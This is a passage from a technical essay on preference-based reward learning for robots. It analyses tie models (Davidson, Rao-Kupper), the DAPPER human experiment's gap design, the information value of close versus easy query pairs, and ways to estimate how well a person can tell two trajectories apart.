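Kadokawa and colleagues fit their reward model with Bradley-Terry and leave out undecided answers. This does not distort the fit if people behave as in Davidson's model, but it does if they behave as in Rao and Kupper's. In the example above, at a gap of 0.141, a Rao-Kupper judge is right in 90% of their decided answers. To reproduce that 90%, a Bradley-Terry reward model has to set the difference in score at about 2.2, though the true value is 1.4. The reward model would still put the robots in the right order, so the error is not serious, but it would be too confident about close pairs.

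Both models can also replace Bradley-Terry in training, so that ties contribute to the fit. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies them to votes on pairs of chatbots, where an earlier method counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. Chen and colleagues tested them in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. With standard training, translations and summaries got worse when the researchers added near-tied pairs and labelled the slightly better text in each as the winner. Performance did not fall when they labelled the same pairs as ties and used either tie model. Because automatic scores decided which pairs were near ties, these experiments are evidence for the training method but not for a theory of how people judge.

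### The test with five people

Kadokawa and colleagues based the simulated annotator's thresholds on a human experiment. They combined five body heights (29, 37, 45, 53 and 61 cm) with five tilts (-8, -4, 0, 4 and 8 degrees) and trained a separate policy for each of the 25 postures. They then used videos of these policies to prepare 105 queries, chosen to cover a variety of gaps.

Five participants answered all 105 queries, each in a different random order, which takes roughly 12 minutes at about 7 seconds per answer. They used the screen from the opening example, so the reference video stayed in view. The researchers told them to judge only height and tilt, not gait. Everyone had the same target, so the researchers could treat the policy with the smaller distance to it as the correct answer.

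At small gaps, participants pressed "Can't decide" on around 60% of queries. This share fell as the gap grew, and above 0.4 all five participants stated a preference on every query. The preferences they stated were correct more than 80% of the time at every gap level, and always correct above 0.3. Kadokawa and colleagues concluded that people decide consistently when the gap is above 0.4, while decisions below it depend on the individual. They based the thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on these results.

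The results rule out a fixed threshold shared by everyone. A judge with a threshold of 0.2 would decide none of the queries at small gaps, but the participants decided about 40% of them. For every 100 such queries, that amounts to more than 32 correct labels and fewer than 8 wrong ones, while the simulated annotator would give none. The simulated annotator therefore answers too few close queries and is too reliable on the ones it does answer. Experiments that use it probably exaggerate how much time people waste on close pairs, and they leave out the damage from wrong labels.

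A model that allows ties fits the pattern better. If we assume that people are undecided 60% of the time at a gap of zero, Davidson's model can match the results with a score difference of 24 times the gap. It then predicts that people can't decide 35% of the time at a gap of 0.141, 9% at 0.283 and 2% at 0.424. Rao and Kupper's model does about as well with a multiplier of 14, predicting 32%, 7% and 1%. Five people could not have provided enough answers to show which of the two models fits better.

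It is also possible that each participant had their own sharp threshold. If three people never decided at small gaps and two always did, the average would be 60% undecided even though no individual's answers changed gradually. Checking this would require a separate curve for each person. A method that learns from a single user should adapt to that user's threshold if thresholds are sharp, but should allow for mixed answers to the same query if they are not.

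### How much five gaps can show

The postures limited the test to five gap sizes. After rescaling, each posture's height is 0, 0.2 or 0.4 from the target, and so is its tilt. A posture's total error is therefore 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. After division by √2, the gap between any two postures can only be 0, 0.141, 0.283, 0.424 or 0.566. The 25 postures form 300 possible pairs, which are divided among the gap sizes as follows.

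| Gap | Possible pairs | Pairs in which each robot is better on one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.141 | 132 | 24 |
| 0.283 | 72 | 0 |
| 0.424 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.566 | 4 | 0 |

No pair has a gap between 0.283 and 0.424, a range that contains both the 0.3 and 0.4 thresholds. If every policy hit its nominal posture, a person with a threshold of 0.3 and one with a threshold of 0.4 would give identical answers to all 105 queries, so the test could not distinguish them. The policies presumably missed their postures slightly. But even if both robots missed by 0.02, the limit for a successful policy, the gap would change by at most 0.04, leaving no pairs between about 0.32 and 0.38. The researchers report different cutoffs for perfect accuracy (0.3) and for universal decisions (0.4), which suggests that the measured gaps did spread out somewhat, but the difference between the cutoffs would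 then depend on small, accidental variations in training.

The human test can't show whether real users resemble "Medium" or "Large", which matters because the two settings give different results in simulation. According to Kadokawa and colleagues, "Large" is the setting at which methods that compare clips from a single policy fail to learn the target posture at all. "Small" has better support as a separate level, because the human test includes pairs on either side of 0.2, at 0.141 and 0.283.

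The last column of the table shows that in every pair with a gap of 0.283 or more, one robot is at least as good as the other on both height and tilt. Trade-offs occur only at gaps of 0 and 0.141, so the participants' decisions may have become easier as the gap grew partly because the trade-offs disappeared. A fairer test would include pairs such as a level robot at 25 cm and a robot at the ideal 45 cm with a tilt of 2 degrees. Their gap is also 0.283, but choosing the second robot means accepting some tilt. In the tasks with four or six features, trade-offs can have gaps above 0.3 or even 0.4, so the perfect scores from the posture test may not carry over to those tasks.

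Trade-offs could also explain why people answered so many queries at small gaps. In 40 of the 68 possible pairs with no gap, a person who weights height and tilt unequally has a real preference. Unequal weights can also produce apparent mistakes. For example, the formula favours a robot at 45 cm with a tilt of 4 degrees over a level one at 29 cm by 0.141, but a person who cares mostly about a level body may choose the level robot, and the researchers would have counted this as a mistake.

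Having only five participants also limits the conclusions. Only 28 possible pairs have a gap above 0.4, so unless pairs were repeated, the perfect record at that level comes from at most 140 answers. That is decent evidence about these five people but not about people in general. Even if 45% of the population sometimes failed to decide at that level, a random sample of five would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

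Finally, the test measured how well people match videos to a target that someone else chose. This was sensible for a first experiment, because scoring an answer as right or wrong requires knowing the ideal. But someone training a robot to their own taste has no reference video, and would probably press "Can't decide" at gaps where the participants had no trouble. The three thresholds are therefore best read as estimates of visual discrimination under favourable conditions.

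### A test with larger and smaller differences in return

Mu and colleagues ran a similar check for *CLARIFY*, their method for avoiding pairs that people find unclear. Their simulated annotator also has a threshold, but applies it to returns, skipping a query when the two clips' returns differ by less than $\epsilon$ times the clip length times the average reward per step. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 or 0.7 and call it the "skip rate", though it sets the size of the threshold, not the share of queries skipped.

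An experiment tested whether people behave this way by showing labellers pairs of clips with three sizes of difference in return. For two robot-arm tasks, turning a dial and hammering a nail, the differences were 300, 100 and 10. For a simulated walking figure, they were 30, 10 and 1. Each clip had 50 steps and lasted 1.5 seconds, so the walking figure's rewards differed by an average of 0.6 per step in the easiest pairs and 0.02 in the hardest. There were 20 queries for each difference, across three random seeds. Labellers answered a larger share of the queries, and labelled more accurately, when the difference in return was larger.

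The agreement with the *DAPPER* test is useful because the robots, tasks and measure of difficulty are all different. In both cases, close pairs produced more undecided answers and more mistakes, a combination that neither plain Bradley-Terry nor an error-free threshold predicts. But three points per task can only show that the curve goes up, not whether it rises smoothly or jumps somewhere between 10 and 100.

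The labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and what result to expect, so they may have been more discerning than an ordinary user. They followed written instructions that ranked the criteria. For the hammer, they first compared the position of the hammerhead and whether it hit the nail properly, then the grip if the positions were similar, and then the orientation of the hammer if they still could not choose. A return adds everything up, so a clip with a slightly better hammer position and a much worse grip could be preferred under the instructions despite having a lower return. Such conflicts are most likely to change the order of close pairs, and some of the "errors" there may have come from the mismatch between the two rules.

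### What a better measurement would need

A better test would produce a psychometric curve for each person, showing how likely they are to give each answer as the gap grows. Davidson's model describes this curve with two numbers. The tie parameter $\delta$ sets how often the person declines to choose when there is no gap, and a multiplier converts gaps into differences in score. An experimenter could fit both numbers to one person's answers and check whether a sharp threshold fits those answers better.

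The curve would also show how misleading a single threshold can be. Someone with $\delta = 3$ and a multiplier of 10 is undecided half the time at a gap of 0.19 and 10% of the time at 0.66, so either gap could be called their threshold. Instead of using a threshold, a simulated annotator could draw its answers at random from the fitted curve, which would produce both hesitation and mistakes at realistic rates.

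Fitting the curve requires more closely spaced gaps, especially between 0.2 and 0.45. Steps of 0.05 would be practical, since a gap of 0.05 is a height difference of 2.8 cm when both robots are level and on the same side of the target height. The experimenter should calculate each gap from the motion in the video, not from the posture the policy was supposed to learn. At each gap, some pairs should differ in only one feature and others should involve a trade-off, so that the experimenter can separate the effect of the gap from the effect of weighing height against tilt.

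Pairs should also appear more than once, with left and right swapped, to distinguish stable preferences from guesses. If a person picks the same robot every time even though the calculated gap is zero, they have a preference that the formula doesn't capture, perhaps because they weight the features unequally. If their picks vary, they are guessing. Ten gaps with 20 answers each would take about 23 minutes per person at 7 seconds an answer. The undecided share at any one gap would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the true share is 50%, but the fitted curve would be more precise because it uses all 200 answers.

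Whether a person answers "Can't decide" depends on their caution as well as their ability to see the difference between the trajectories. One person may press the button whenever they have any doubt, while another presses it only when they see no difference. To separate caution from ability, the experimenter could sometimes ask for a guess after a "Can't decide" answer. If a person's guesses are right much more than half the time, they could tell which trajectory was better but were reluctant to commit.

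The experiment would need dozens of participants to estimate how much people differ, ideally people who had never worked with robots. Some of them should judge by their own ideal. For instance, each could adjust a simulated robot's height and tilt until they liked the result, then answer queries without seeing it again. The experimenter would know the target and could still calculate the gap and the label accuracy. Repeating the queries with the chosen posture on screen would show how much of the difficulty comes from keeping an ideal in mind.

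## What one answer teaches at different gaps

Kadokawa and colleagues argue that training needs fewer queries when preference discriminability is high. Queries with small gaps waste time, but so can queries with very large gaps, since the reward model may already predict the answer. The value of a close query also depends on how people answer when they are torn and how the software handles "can't decide".

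### The cost of lost answers

In the human test, participants could not decide on about 60% of queries at small gaps, and an answer took about 7 seconds. If the software discards undecided answers, only 40% of queries at small gaps produce a usable label, so each label takes about 7/0.4 = 17.5 seconds on average. Above a gap of 0.4, where participants always decided, a label takes about 7 seconds. Collecting 300 labels would therefore take about 87.5 minutes at small gaps and 35 minutes at large ones.

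The delay is much worse if the software does not replace queries that produce no label. If only four of the ten queries in a *DAPPER* round produce a label, 300 labels take 75 rounds instead of 30, or about 17 hours instead of seven. Asking 25 queries a round would bring the yield back to ten labels and add less than two minutes to each round.

Hard queries may also take longer to answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the bar closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. If robot videos follow the same pattern, a label at a small gap would take more than 17.5 seconds.

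### Wrong answers and the inverse-square law

One way to measure the cost of wrong answers is to ask the same query repeatedly and count how many answers it takes before the majority is right 95% of the time. If each answer is independently right with probability $p$, the number is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2.71\,p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. In the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ depends on the difference in score $s$. Close to 50%, $p$ exceeds one half by about $s/4$, so the formula becomes

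$$n \approx \frac{10.8}{s^2}$$

The number of answers needed follows an inverse-square law, so halving the difference in score quadruples it. The table uses the rate from the earlier example, where the difference in score is ten times the gap. The heights are for two level robots on the same side of the target.

| Each answer is right | Gap | Height difference | Answers needed | Time at 7 seconds each |
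|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.020 | 1.1 cm | about 270 | 31 minutes |
| 70% | 0.085 | 4.8 cm | about 15 | under 2 minutes |
| 90% | 0.220 | 12.4 cm | 3 | 21 seconds |

The gap between a perfect policy and one that only just meets the *DAPPER* criterion for success is 0.02. At this rate, comparing the two directly would take about 270 answers, similar to the few hundred queries that Kadokawa and colleagues expect a whole task to need.

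The participants were more reliable than they appear in the first row, since more than 80% of their decided answers were correct at every gap. At exactly 80% reliability, a majority vote needs seven labels, which take about two minutes at 17.5 seconds each. Above a gap of 0.4, a single 7-second answer was enough. This is a strong argument for discriminability, but the calculation assumes that errors are independent. Someone who picks the "wrong" robot because they give tilt more weight than the formula does will probably pick it all seven times.

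*On the number of trials needed to distinguish similar alternatives* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2022) proves an inverse-square law for a slightly different question, whether two alternatives differ at all. For simple pairs and a 5% error rate, the formula gives about $43/s^2$ answers. This is four times the number above because the test has to distinguish a difference of $s$ from 0, while a majority vote only has to distinguish $s$ from $-s$, which is twice as far away. The proof covers only very small differences, but on several real datasets most tests stayed within 3% of the predicted relationship.

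The number of answers needed also depends on the judge. Xing models each choice by multiplying the true difference in reward by an attention factor, $\beta$, which also includes the effects of effort and eyesight. In the bar experiment, the most sensitive person's factor was six times the least sensitive person's. For bars one step apart in closeness to the target, the most sensitive person would be right 94% of the time and the least sensitive 61%, so a majority vote would need 3 answers from the first or 53 from the second. Xing also proves that any method needs at least about $3.2/(\beta\delta)^2$ labels to find the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error, where $\delta$ is the true difference in reward. Since $\beta\delta$ is the difference in score, better statistical methods cannot remove the inverse-square law for a single pair.

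### Why very easy pairs teach little

Judged by majority votes alone, a larger gap is always better. But a reward model has to learn how much each feature matters so that it can score motions nobody has compared. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of features. Let $w$ be the list of weights and $x$ the list of differences between the two trajectories' features, so that the predicted probability of choosing A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss for one answer $y$ gives

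$$\nabla L = (p - y)\,x, \qquad \nabla^2 L = p(1-p)\,x x^{\top}$$

The first expression is the answer's push on the weights. The second is the curvature of the loss, which determines how precisely the answer constrains the weights. Statisticians call it the *Fisher information*, and it adds up across answers. The outer product $xx^{\top}$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $x_i x_j$, so it is large when the trajectories differ a lot. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when both answers are equally likely, and it approaches zero as one answer becomes certain. Real reward models are not simple weighted sums, but *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the formula to the last layer of a neural network, where the score is a weighted sum of the network's features.

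Suppose the difference between two trajectories grows in size but stays the same in kind. The information from one answer is then proportional to $s^2 p(1-p)$, where $s = w \cdot x$ is the difference in reward and $p$ is the probability that the person answers correctly. As the difference grows, $s^2$ increases and $p(1-p)$ falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s \tanh(s/2) = 2$, so the information is greatest at $s \approx 2.4$, where the person is right about 92% of the time.

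| Difference in reward | Person is right | Information, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 5% |

Shen and colleagues compare very easy pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player. They tested the formula on reward models for language models. Choosing pairs by their information worked better than choosing those with either the closest or the furthest apart predicted scores. But other reward models supplied the answers, so the experiments do not show how human hesitation would change the result.

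The most informative difference is smaller if people sometimes answer carelessly. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the best difference is about 2, where the person is right 84% of the time. Even there, an answer carries about 40% less information than a careful judge's answer can.

The formula applies to a reward model whose weights are already close to right and only need refining. Early in training, the model may do no better than chance at predicting which of two trajectories is better. An answer that is right 99% of the time then provides 0.92 bits of information about which is better, out of a possible 1. An answer that is right 70% of the time provides 0.12 bits, and one that is right 55% of the time provides 0.007. Easy pairs are therefore most useful at the start, and harder ones become worth asking about once the model can predict the easy answers.

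Aiming for a difference of 2.4 also requires knowing the reward, which the software has not yet learned. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) describes this as local optimality, meaning the best set of comparisons depends on the unknown parameters.

It is also unclear which gap corresponds to a reward difference of 2.4. If the difference in reward is ten times the gap, the best gap is 0.24, and an answer at a gap of 0.4 still gives 64% of the maximum information. If it is 24 times the gap, as in the version of Davidson's model that matched the human test, the best gap is 0.1, and an answer at 0.4 gives only about 1% of the maximum. Five participants are too few to determine which multiple is right, so there is no good evidence yet that queries with gaps above 0.4 are the best for fine-tuning a reward model, even though people answer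 them perfectly.

### Two very different motions that are equally good

A level robot at 29 cm has an error of 0.4 in height, and a robot at the ideal 45 cm with a tilt of 8 degrees has an error of 0.4 in incline. With equal weights, the gap between them is 0, even though they look very different.

When two robots are equally close to the ideal, Bradley-Terry predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If one robot's height error is 0.4 larger and the other's incline error is 0.4 larger, every entry in the information table has a size of 0.04. A perfect robot and one that is 16 cm too high and tilted by 8 degrees also differ by 0.4 on each feature, but the gap between them is 0.566. With the log-odds set to ten times the gap, $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0035 and each entry is 0.00056. By this formula, the query that the simulated annotator can never answer is 72 times as informative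 as the one that everybody gets right.

The two queries also give different information. The answer to the easy query, in which one robot is worse on both features, depends on the sum of the two weights, which is how much errors matter overall. When each robot is better on one feature, the answer depends on the difference between the weights, which shows how much tilt the person would accept for a better height. Repeating the easy query would never show this trade-off.

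According to *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019), work on paired comparisons often assumes that both options are equally likely to be chosen, which simplifies the information matrix. This assumption fixes $p(1-p)$ at 0.25, so the best pairs depend only on how the options differ, not on discriminability.

Whether a robot's reward model can use this information depends on what people do when they can't tell which trajectory is better. If they pick at random, a roughly even split over many answers shows that the weights are about equal. If they press "Can't decide" every time, *DAPPER*'s reward model learns nothing, however often the question is repeated. If the software instead labels these answers 0.5, each one contributes as much curvature as a decided answer, because the formula for the information does not include the label $y$.

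A single undecided answer can be informative if the person's threshold is known. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the two weights add up to 2. If the person can't decide between the 29 cm robot and the tilted one, neither weight is more than about 3.3 times the other. The same answer about two robots at 45 and 46 cm would give no information about the weight of tilt, because both robots are level.

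But "can't decide" does not always mean that the options are equally good. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. If a robot's feet land in the wrong order but move too fast for the viewer to notice, labelling the undecided answer 0.5 would teach the reward model that the order does not matter. The separate "tie" and "can't tell" buttons that Christiano and colleagues used would help if viewers realise they have missed something.

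### How much information ties add

Davidson's model, which gives "can't decide" its own probability, shows how much a method loses by discarding ties. With a tie parameter of 3 and a reward difference of 2, the person picks the better trajectory 44.7% of the time, picks the worse one 6.0% of the time and can't decide 49.3% of the time.

If the software discards ties, a query produces a usable answer 50.7% of the time. The decided answers follow Bradley-Terry, so each carries $0.881 \times 0.119 = 0.105$ units of information about the difference in reward. The average information per query is $0.507 \times 0.105 = 0.053$.

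If the software keeps ties, it can give each answer 1 point for the better robot, 0 for the worse one and half a point for a tie. In Davidson's model, the information about the difference in reward equals the variance of these points, as long as the software already knows the tie parameter. The average is $0.447 + 0.493/2 = 0.693$, so the variance is

$$0.447 \times 1^2 + 0.493 \times 0.5^2 - 0.693^2 \approx 0.089$$

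Keeping ties thus gives 68% more information, so the same precision takes about 40% fewer queries. The next table repeats the calculation for other differences. Its last column is for queries without a "Can't decide" button, assuming that people's forced choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Difference in reward | Ties discarded | Ties kept | No tie button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
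| 1 | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.089 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.018 |

When the two trajectories are equally good, ties add no information about the difference between them, and all of it comes from the 40% of answers that name a side. This is because the tie rate peaks at that point and barely changes with a slight change in the difference. Ties help most with easier pairs, where an occasional tie is evidence that the difference is not enormous. If the software stretches a pair as before, the best difference in reward is about 2.8 with ties discarded and about 5.4 with ties kept. Keeping ties therefore makes easy pairs more useful, although at 5.4 most of the benefit depends on having the right tie parameter.

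According to the last column, forced choices would be more informative for close pairs, but only if people guess better than chance whenever there is a real difference.

Software that keeps ties also needs a suitable model for them. If it labels ties 0.5 and fits ordinary Bradley-Terry, the better robot in the example appears to win 69% of the time, and the software estimates a difference of 0.81 instead of 2. Xing found the same shrinkage in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 31% of the votes were ties, and counting each as half a win moved every estimated difference towards zero. This makes the reward model underconfident, though for a single pair it does not change which option ranks higher. The software can avoid the problem by fitting Davidson's model instead.

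### How precisely decided answers can locate the ideal

A judge with a sharp threshold makes no mistakes, but the trajectories they choose can only locate their ideal to within a certain margin. Suppose height is the only feature, so that the distance to the ideal is simply the rescaled height error. Let $y$ now stand for the ideal height, and let the judge compare two robots at heights $a$ and $b$, with the midpoint $m = (a+b)/2$. If the ideal lies between them, the gap is

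$$|(y - a) - (b - y)| = 2\,|y - m|$$

The judge names a side only if the gap exceeds the threshold $t$, so the midpoint must be more than $t/2$ from the ideal. This is also true when the ideal lies outside the pair, because the gap is then the distance between the two heights, and the midpoint is at least half that distance from the ideal.

Each decided answer shows which side of the midpoint the ideal is on. The judge can decide only when the midpoint is more than $t/2$ from the ideal, so knowing the side each time cannot narrow the ideal to an interval smaller than $t$. With a threshold of 0.3 and a height range of 40 cm, that interval is at least 12 cm wide. If the ideal is 45 cm, this information cannot rule out any height between 39 and 51 cm, however many queries the judge answers.

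A similar limit applies to any number of features. Moving the ideal by a distance $e$ changes each trajectory's distance to it by at most $e$, so the gap changes by at most $2e$. A decided answer can reverse only if $e$ is more than $t/2$. In the posture task with a threshold of 0.3, every ideal within 0.15 of the true one is consistent with all the decided answers, including a level robot 8.5 cm too high or too low. The *DAPPER* criterion for success is a distance of 0.02, which is 7.5 times stricter.

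Ties are one possible source of the extra precision. Suppose the ideal is 45 cm, the threshold is equivalent to 12 cm and each query compares two robots whose heights are 20 cm apart. The judge can choose between them when the midpoint of their heights is 38 or 52 cm, but not when it is 40 or 50 cm. The undecided range must therefore begin between 38 and 40 cm and end between 50 and 52 cm. The ideal is at the centre of that range, so it lies between 44 and 46 cm. This works even if the software isn't given the threshold.

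If the software knows the threshold, it can reach the same result without ties. A decided answer at a midpoint of 38 cm means the ideal is at least 6 cm higher, above 44 cm, and a decided answer at 52 cm means the ideal is below 46 cm.

The reward model's smoothness can also influence where the reward peaks. A neural network tends to fit a smooth curve through its training data, so it may place the peak halfway between the two nearest decided midpoints. For 38 and 52 cm, that is 45 cm, which happens to be the ideal. If they were 38 and 58 cm, the peak would be at 48 cm, which is 3 cm too high.

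*DAPPER*'s reward model receives neither the ties nor the threshold, so its precision depends on smoothness. The discriminator does learn from ties and influences which policies the software trains, so ties may help indirectly. Kadokawa and colleagues also count queries only until a policy is within 0.02 of the target. They can detect this because they know the target, but software working with a real user could not.

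The limit does not apply to people who, like the participants in the human test, often pick a side even at small gaps and are usually right. Suppose a judge follows a Bradley-Terry model in which the log-odds of choosing the better robot are ten times the gap. The software must determine whether the ideal height is above or below 45 cm, and the true ideal is 1.1 cm above. Comparing level robots at 29 and 61 cm gives a gap of 0.04, because raising the ideal moves it closer to the robot at 61 cm and further from the one at 29 cm. A majority vote would need about 68 answers, a quarter of the 270 needed to compare a perfect robot with one that is 1.1 cm off.

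### How many labels a full ranking needs

The inverse-square law above applies when a person judges one pair repeatedly. A reward model can do better because it uses the same weights for every pair, so an answer about one pair helps it rank others. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study how many labels it takes to rank every pair in a collection correctly with high probability. The main term in their result still grows with the inverse square of the difference in reward. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches this term when the largest difference in the collection is moderate.

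Their simplest example shows how many labels sharing can save. It has $d$ pairs, each differing in a separate feature. The difference in reward is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A standard method designed to learn every weight equally well needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Their method stops asking about a pair once its ranking is clear, so only the close pair needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and the total is on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For six features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these totals are 600 and 106, leaving out constants and logarithms.

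Zhao and Jun conclude that querying near-ties is informative, almost the opposite of what Kadokawa and colleagues recommend. Part of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about people. In Zhao and Jun's model, every query produces a label and no two options are exactly equal. If people could not decide on 60% of near-ties and the software discarded those answers, each label from a near-tie would take 2.5 queries on average.

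A close pair is also not worth asking about if the reward model can already rank it. Low discriminability does not show whether it can, because it describes only the person's difficulty. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues) separates the noise in people's answers from the model's uncertainty about its own weights. Its bound on ranking errors is largest for pairs where both are high. Two robots at 45 and 47 cm may always be hard for a person to compare, but if the model has already learned from other answers that the ideal is 45 cm, it can rank them without asking.

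The two recommendations also serve different purposes. Bergström and colleagues give the example of a radiologist ordering X-ray images by how strongly they show a disease, where every pair may matter. A robot only needs to end up with a good policy. Confusing two poor walks at distances of 0.40 and 0.41 does almost no harm, since the software will discard both. Fine distinctions matter near the ideal, where *DAPPER* has to separate a policy at 0.05 from one at 0.02. Because of the inverse-square law, comparing such close policies directly takes many answers, and wide pairs on opposite sides of the ideal locate it with fewer.

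## Estimating discriminability when the ideal is unknown

Calculating a gap requires knowing the ideal, which in real use is what the software is meant to learn. The software therefore has to estimate from other evidence whether a person will be able to tell which trajectory is closer to the ideal. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this estimate.

| Evidence | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
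| Past "Can't decide" answers | Two trajectories | Probability that the person will decide |
| Current reward model | Two trajectories | Difference between their predicted rewards |
| Direct questions about difficulty | Two pairs of trajectories | Which pair is easier to judge |
| Response times, or agreement between annotators | Answers already collected | How strong each preference probably was |

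### A discriminator trained on past answers

*DAPPER*'s discriminator is a neural network that takes in two trajectories, one from each policy, and puts out the probability $D$ that the person will be able to rank them. Let $z = 1$ if the person chose a side and $z = 0$ if they pressed "Can't decide". The loss for one query is then

$$L = -\left[\, z \ln D + (1 - z) \ln (1 - D) \,\right]$$

If the discriminator predicts 0.8, a decided answer costs 0.22 and a "Can't decide" costs 1.61.

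The loss printed in *DAPPER* has the preference label $y$ in place of $z$, the binary label for whether a pair is distinguishable. This must be a slip, because Kadokawa and colleagues write that the discriminator should give a high probability to distinguishable pairs and a low one to the rest. In their notation, $y$ is 1 if the older policy wins, 0 if the newest policy wins and 0.5 if the person can't decide. Suppose the newest policy wins 80% of the easy queries. A discriminator trained on $y$ would output about 0.2 for easy pairs and 0.5 for impossible ones, so it would score the impossible pairs as easier to distinguish. A reimplementation should therefore use $z$.

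The discriminator is symmetric, meaning $D(A, B) = D(B, A)$. Swapping the left and right videos changes which button is correct but not whether the person can decide. A simple way to enforce this symmetry is to run the network on both orders and average the results. The network then doesn't have to learn from scarce labels that order is irrelevant.

Kadokawa and colleagues also use Monte Carlo dropout to make the output less erratic. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, usually only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction and averages several runs. If five runs give 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.6. The wide spread suggests that the network hasn't learned much about this pair. Averaging cannot correct an error that all the runs share.

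At every iteration, the software resets the discriminator's parameters and retrains it on the stored answers. Kadokawa and colleagues do this to keep the discriminator from overfitting to the earliest policies, which it would otherwise have seen in every round of training.

The main weakness is that the discriminator has few labels to learn from. Each iteration adds ten queries, so it starts with only ten examples. If the person stated a preference in four of them, the 95% confidence interval for their overall answer rate runs from 12% to 74%, and the discriminator has to learn how that rate varies from pair to pair. The ten queries are also less varied than ten unrelated pairs, because they all include the newest policy. Kadokawa and colleagues warn that early estimates may be noisy or biased, which could misguide exploration because *DAPPER* also uses them to reward new policies for being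 easy to tell apart from old ones. They did not find the instability severe, which they attribute partly to dropout and partly to the small number of features, but they expect it to become more noticeable with higher-dimensional inputs.

With so few examples, the discriminator may also learn the shortcut that a pair is easy to rank whenever its trajectories look different. This rule will fit many of the early answers, because pairs that look alike are always hard to rank. But it fails for level robots at 29 and 61 cm when the ideal is 45 cm, because they look different yet are both 16 cm from the ideal. To predict that pair correctly, the discriminator has to learn roughly where the ideal lies, even though nobody gives it a target.

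Records from earlier users could provide a better start. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), people training simulated robots could skip difficult queries instead of giving noisy answers, and each skip is an example with $z = 0$. A new user may have a different ideal or a different threshold, so these records would be most useful for learning which differences people tend to overlook. Offering a third answer, "About Equal", also consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020).

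Even a perfect discriminator would predict only whether the person answers, not whether the answer is right. For the small gaps in the human test, its correct output would be about 0.4, which counts wrong decisions as much as right ones. If a person always guessed instead of pressing "Can't decide", the discriminator would learn to rate every pair as easy.

### The difference in predicted reward

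The current reward model can be used to estimate discriminability without an extra network. The estimate is the absolute difference between the total rewards the model predicts for the two trajectories. A larger difference suggests that the pair is easier to judge.

Other methods already calculate this margin for different purposes. According to Kadokawa and colleagues, SURF labels a pair automatically, without asking the person, when the predicted preference is clear enough. Uncertainty sampling instead selects pairs with a prediction close to 50%, which a person would find hardest to judge if the reward model were right.

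Some evidence supports the basic idea. When Mu and colleagues tested themselves on clips with known returns, they answered more often and more accurately when the returns differed more. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applies the same measure to chatbot answers scored by a language model. In one of the pairs with the largest margin, the prompt asked for the reply "OK". The answer "OK" scored 10, and an answer that offered help instead scored 2. The pairs with the smallest margins were subtler or ambiguous. These examples make the measure plausible at the extremes, but the scores came from a model that was already trained, whereas a robot's reward model has to estimate margins during training.

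Suppose the reward model was trained only on comparisons between robots below 45 cm, where the taller one was always better, and has extended this pattern to greater heights. If the difference in score is ten times the gap, as in earlier examples, the model scores the 61 cm robot 5.7 higher than the 29 cm robot and predicts a 99.7% probability that the person will choose the taller one. The person, whose ideal is 45 cm, presses "Can't decide". If the model trains only on decided answers, this answer changes nothing, and the software will still rate the pair as one of the easiest available, because its estimate of difficulty depends on the same error about height that the query should have exposed.

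The opposite error is also common early on, because an untrained reward model gives similar scores to everything, so all pairs look hard. A small predicted difference can mean that two trajectories are about equally good or that the model hasn't learned to tell them apart. Training several reward models on the same answers helps to distinguish these cases. If three models predict differences of 3, 0 and -3, the average is zero, but the models disagree about which trajectory is better. Differences of 0.1, 0 and -0.1 are better evidence of a real tie, although all three models could be making the same mistake.

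The scale of the score difference can also change during training. If a reward model ranks every pair in its training data correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. The scores can therefore keep growing as training continues, and a difference of 3 may correspond to a much smaller gap between trajectories after twenty-five rounds than after five. The software can still use the differences to order pairs within a round, but to turn them into answer rates, it must compare them again with the person's actual "Can't decide" answers.

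Simulated benchmarks tend to make this estimate look better than it is. In *PB²* (2025), the simulated annotator answers at random when

$$|R_1 - R_2| < \epsilon \cdot \max(R_1, R_2)$$

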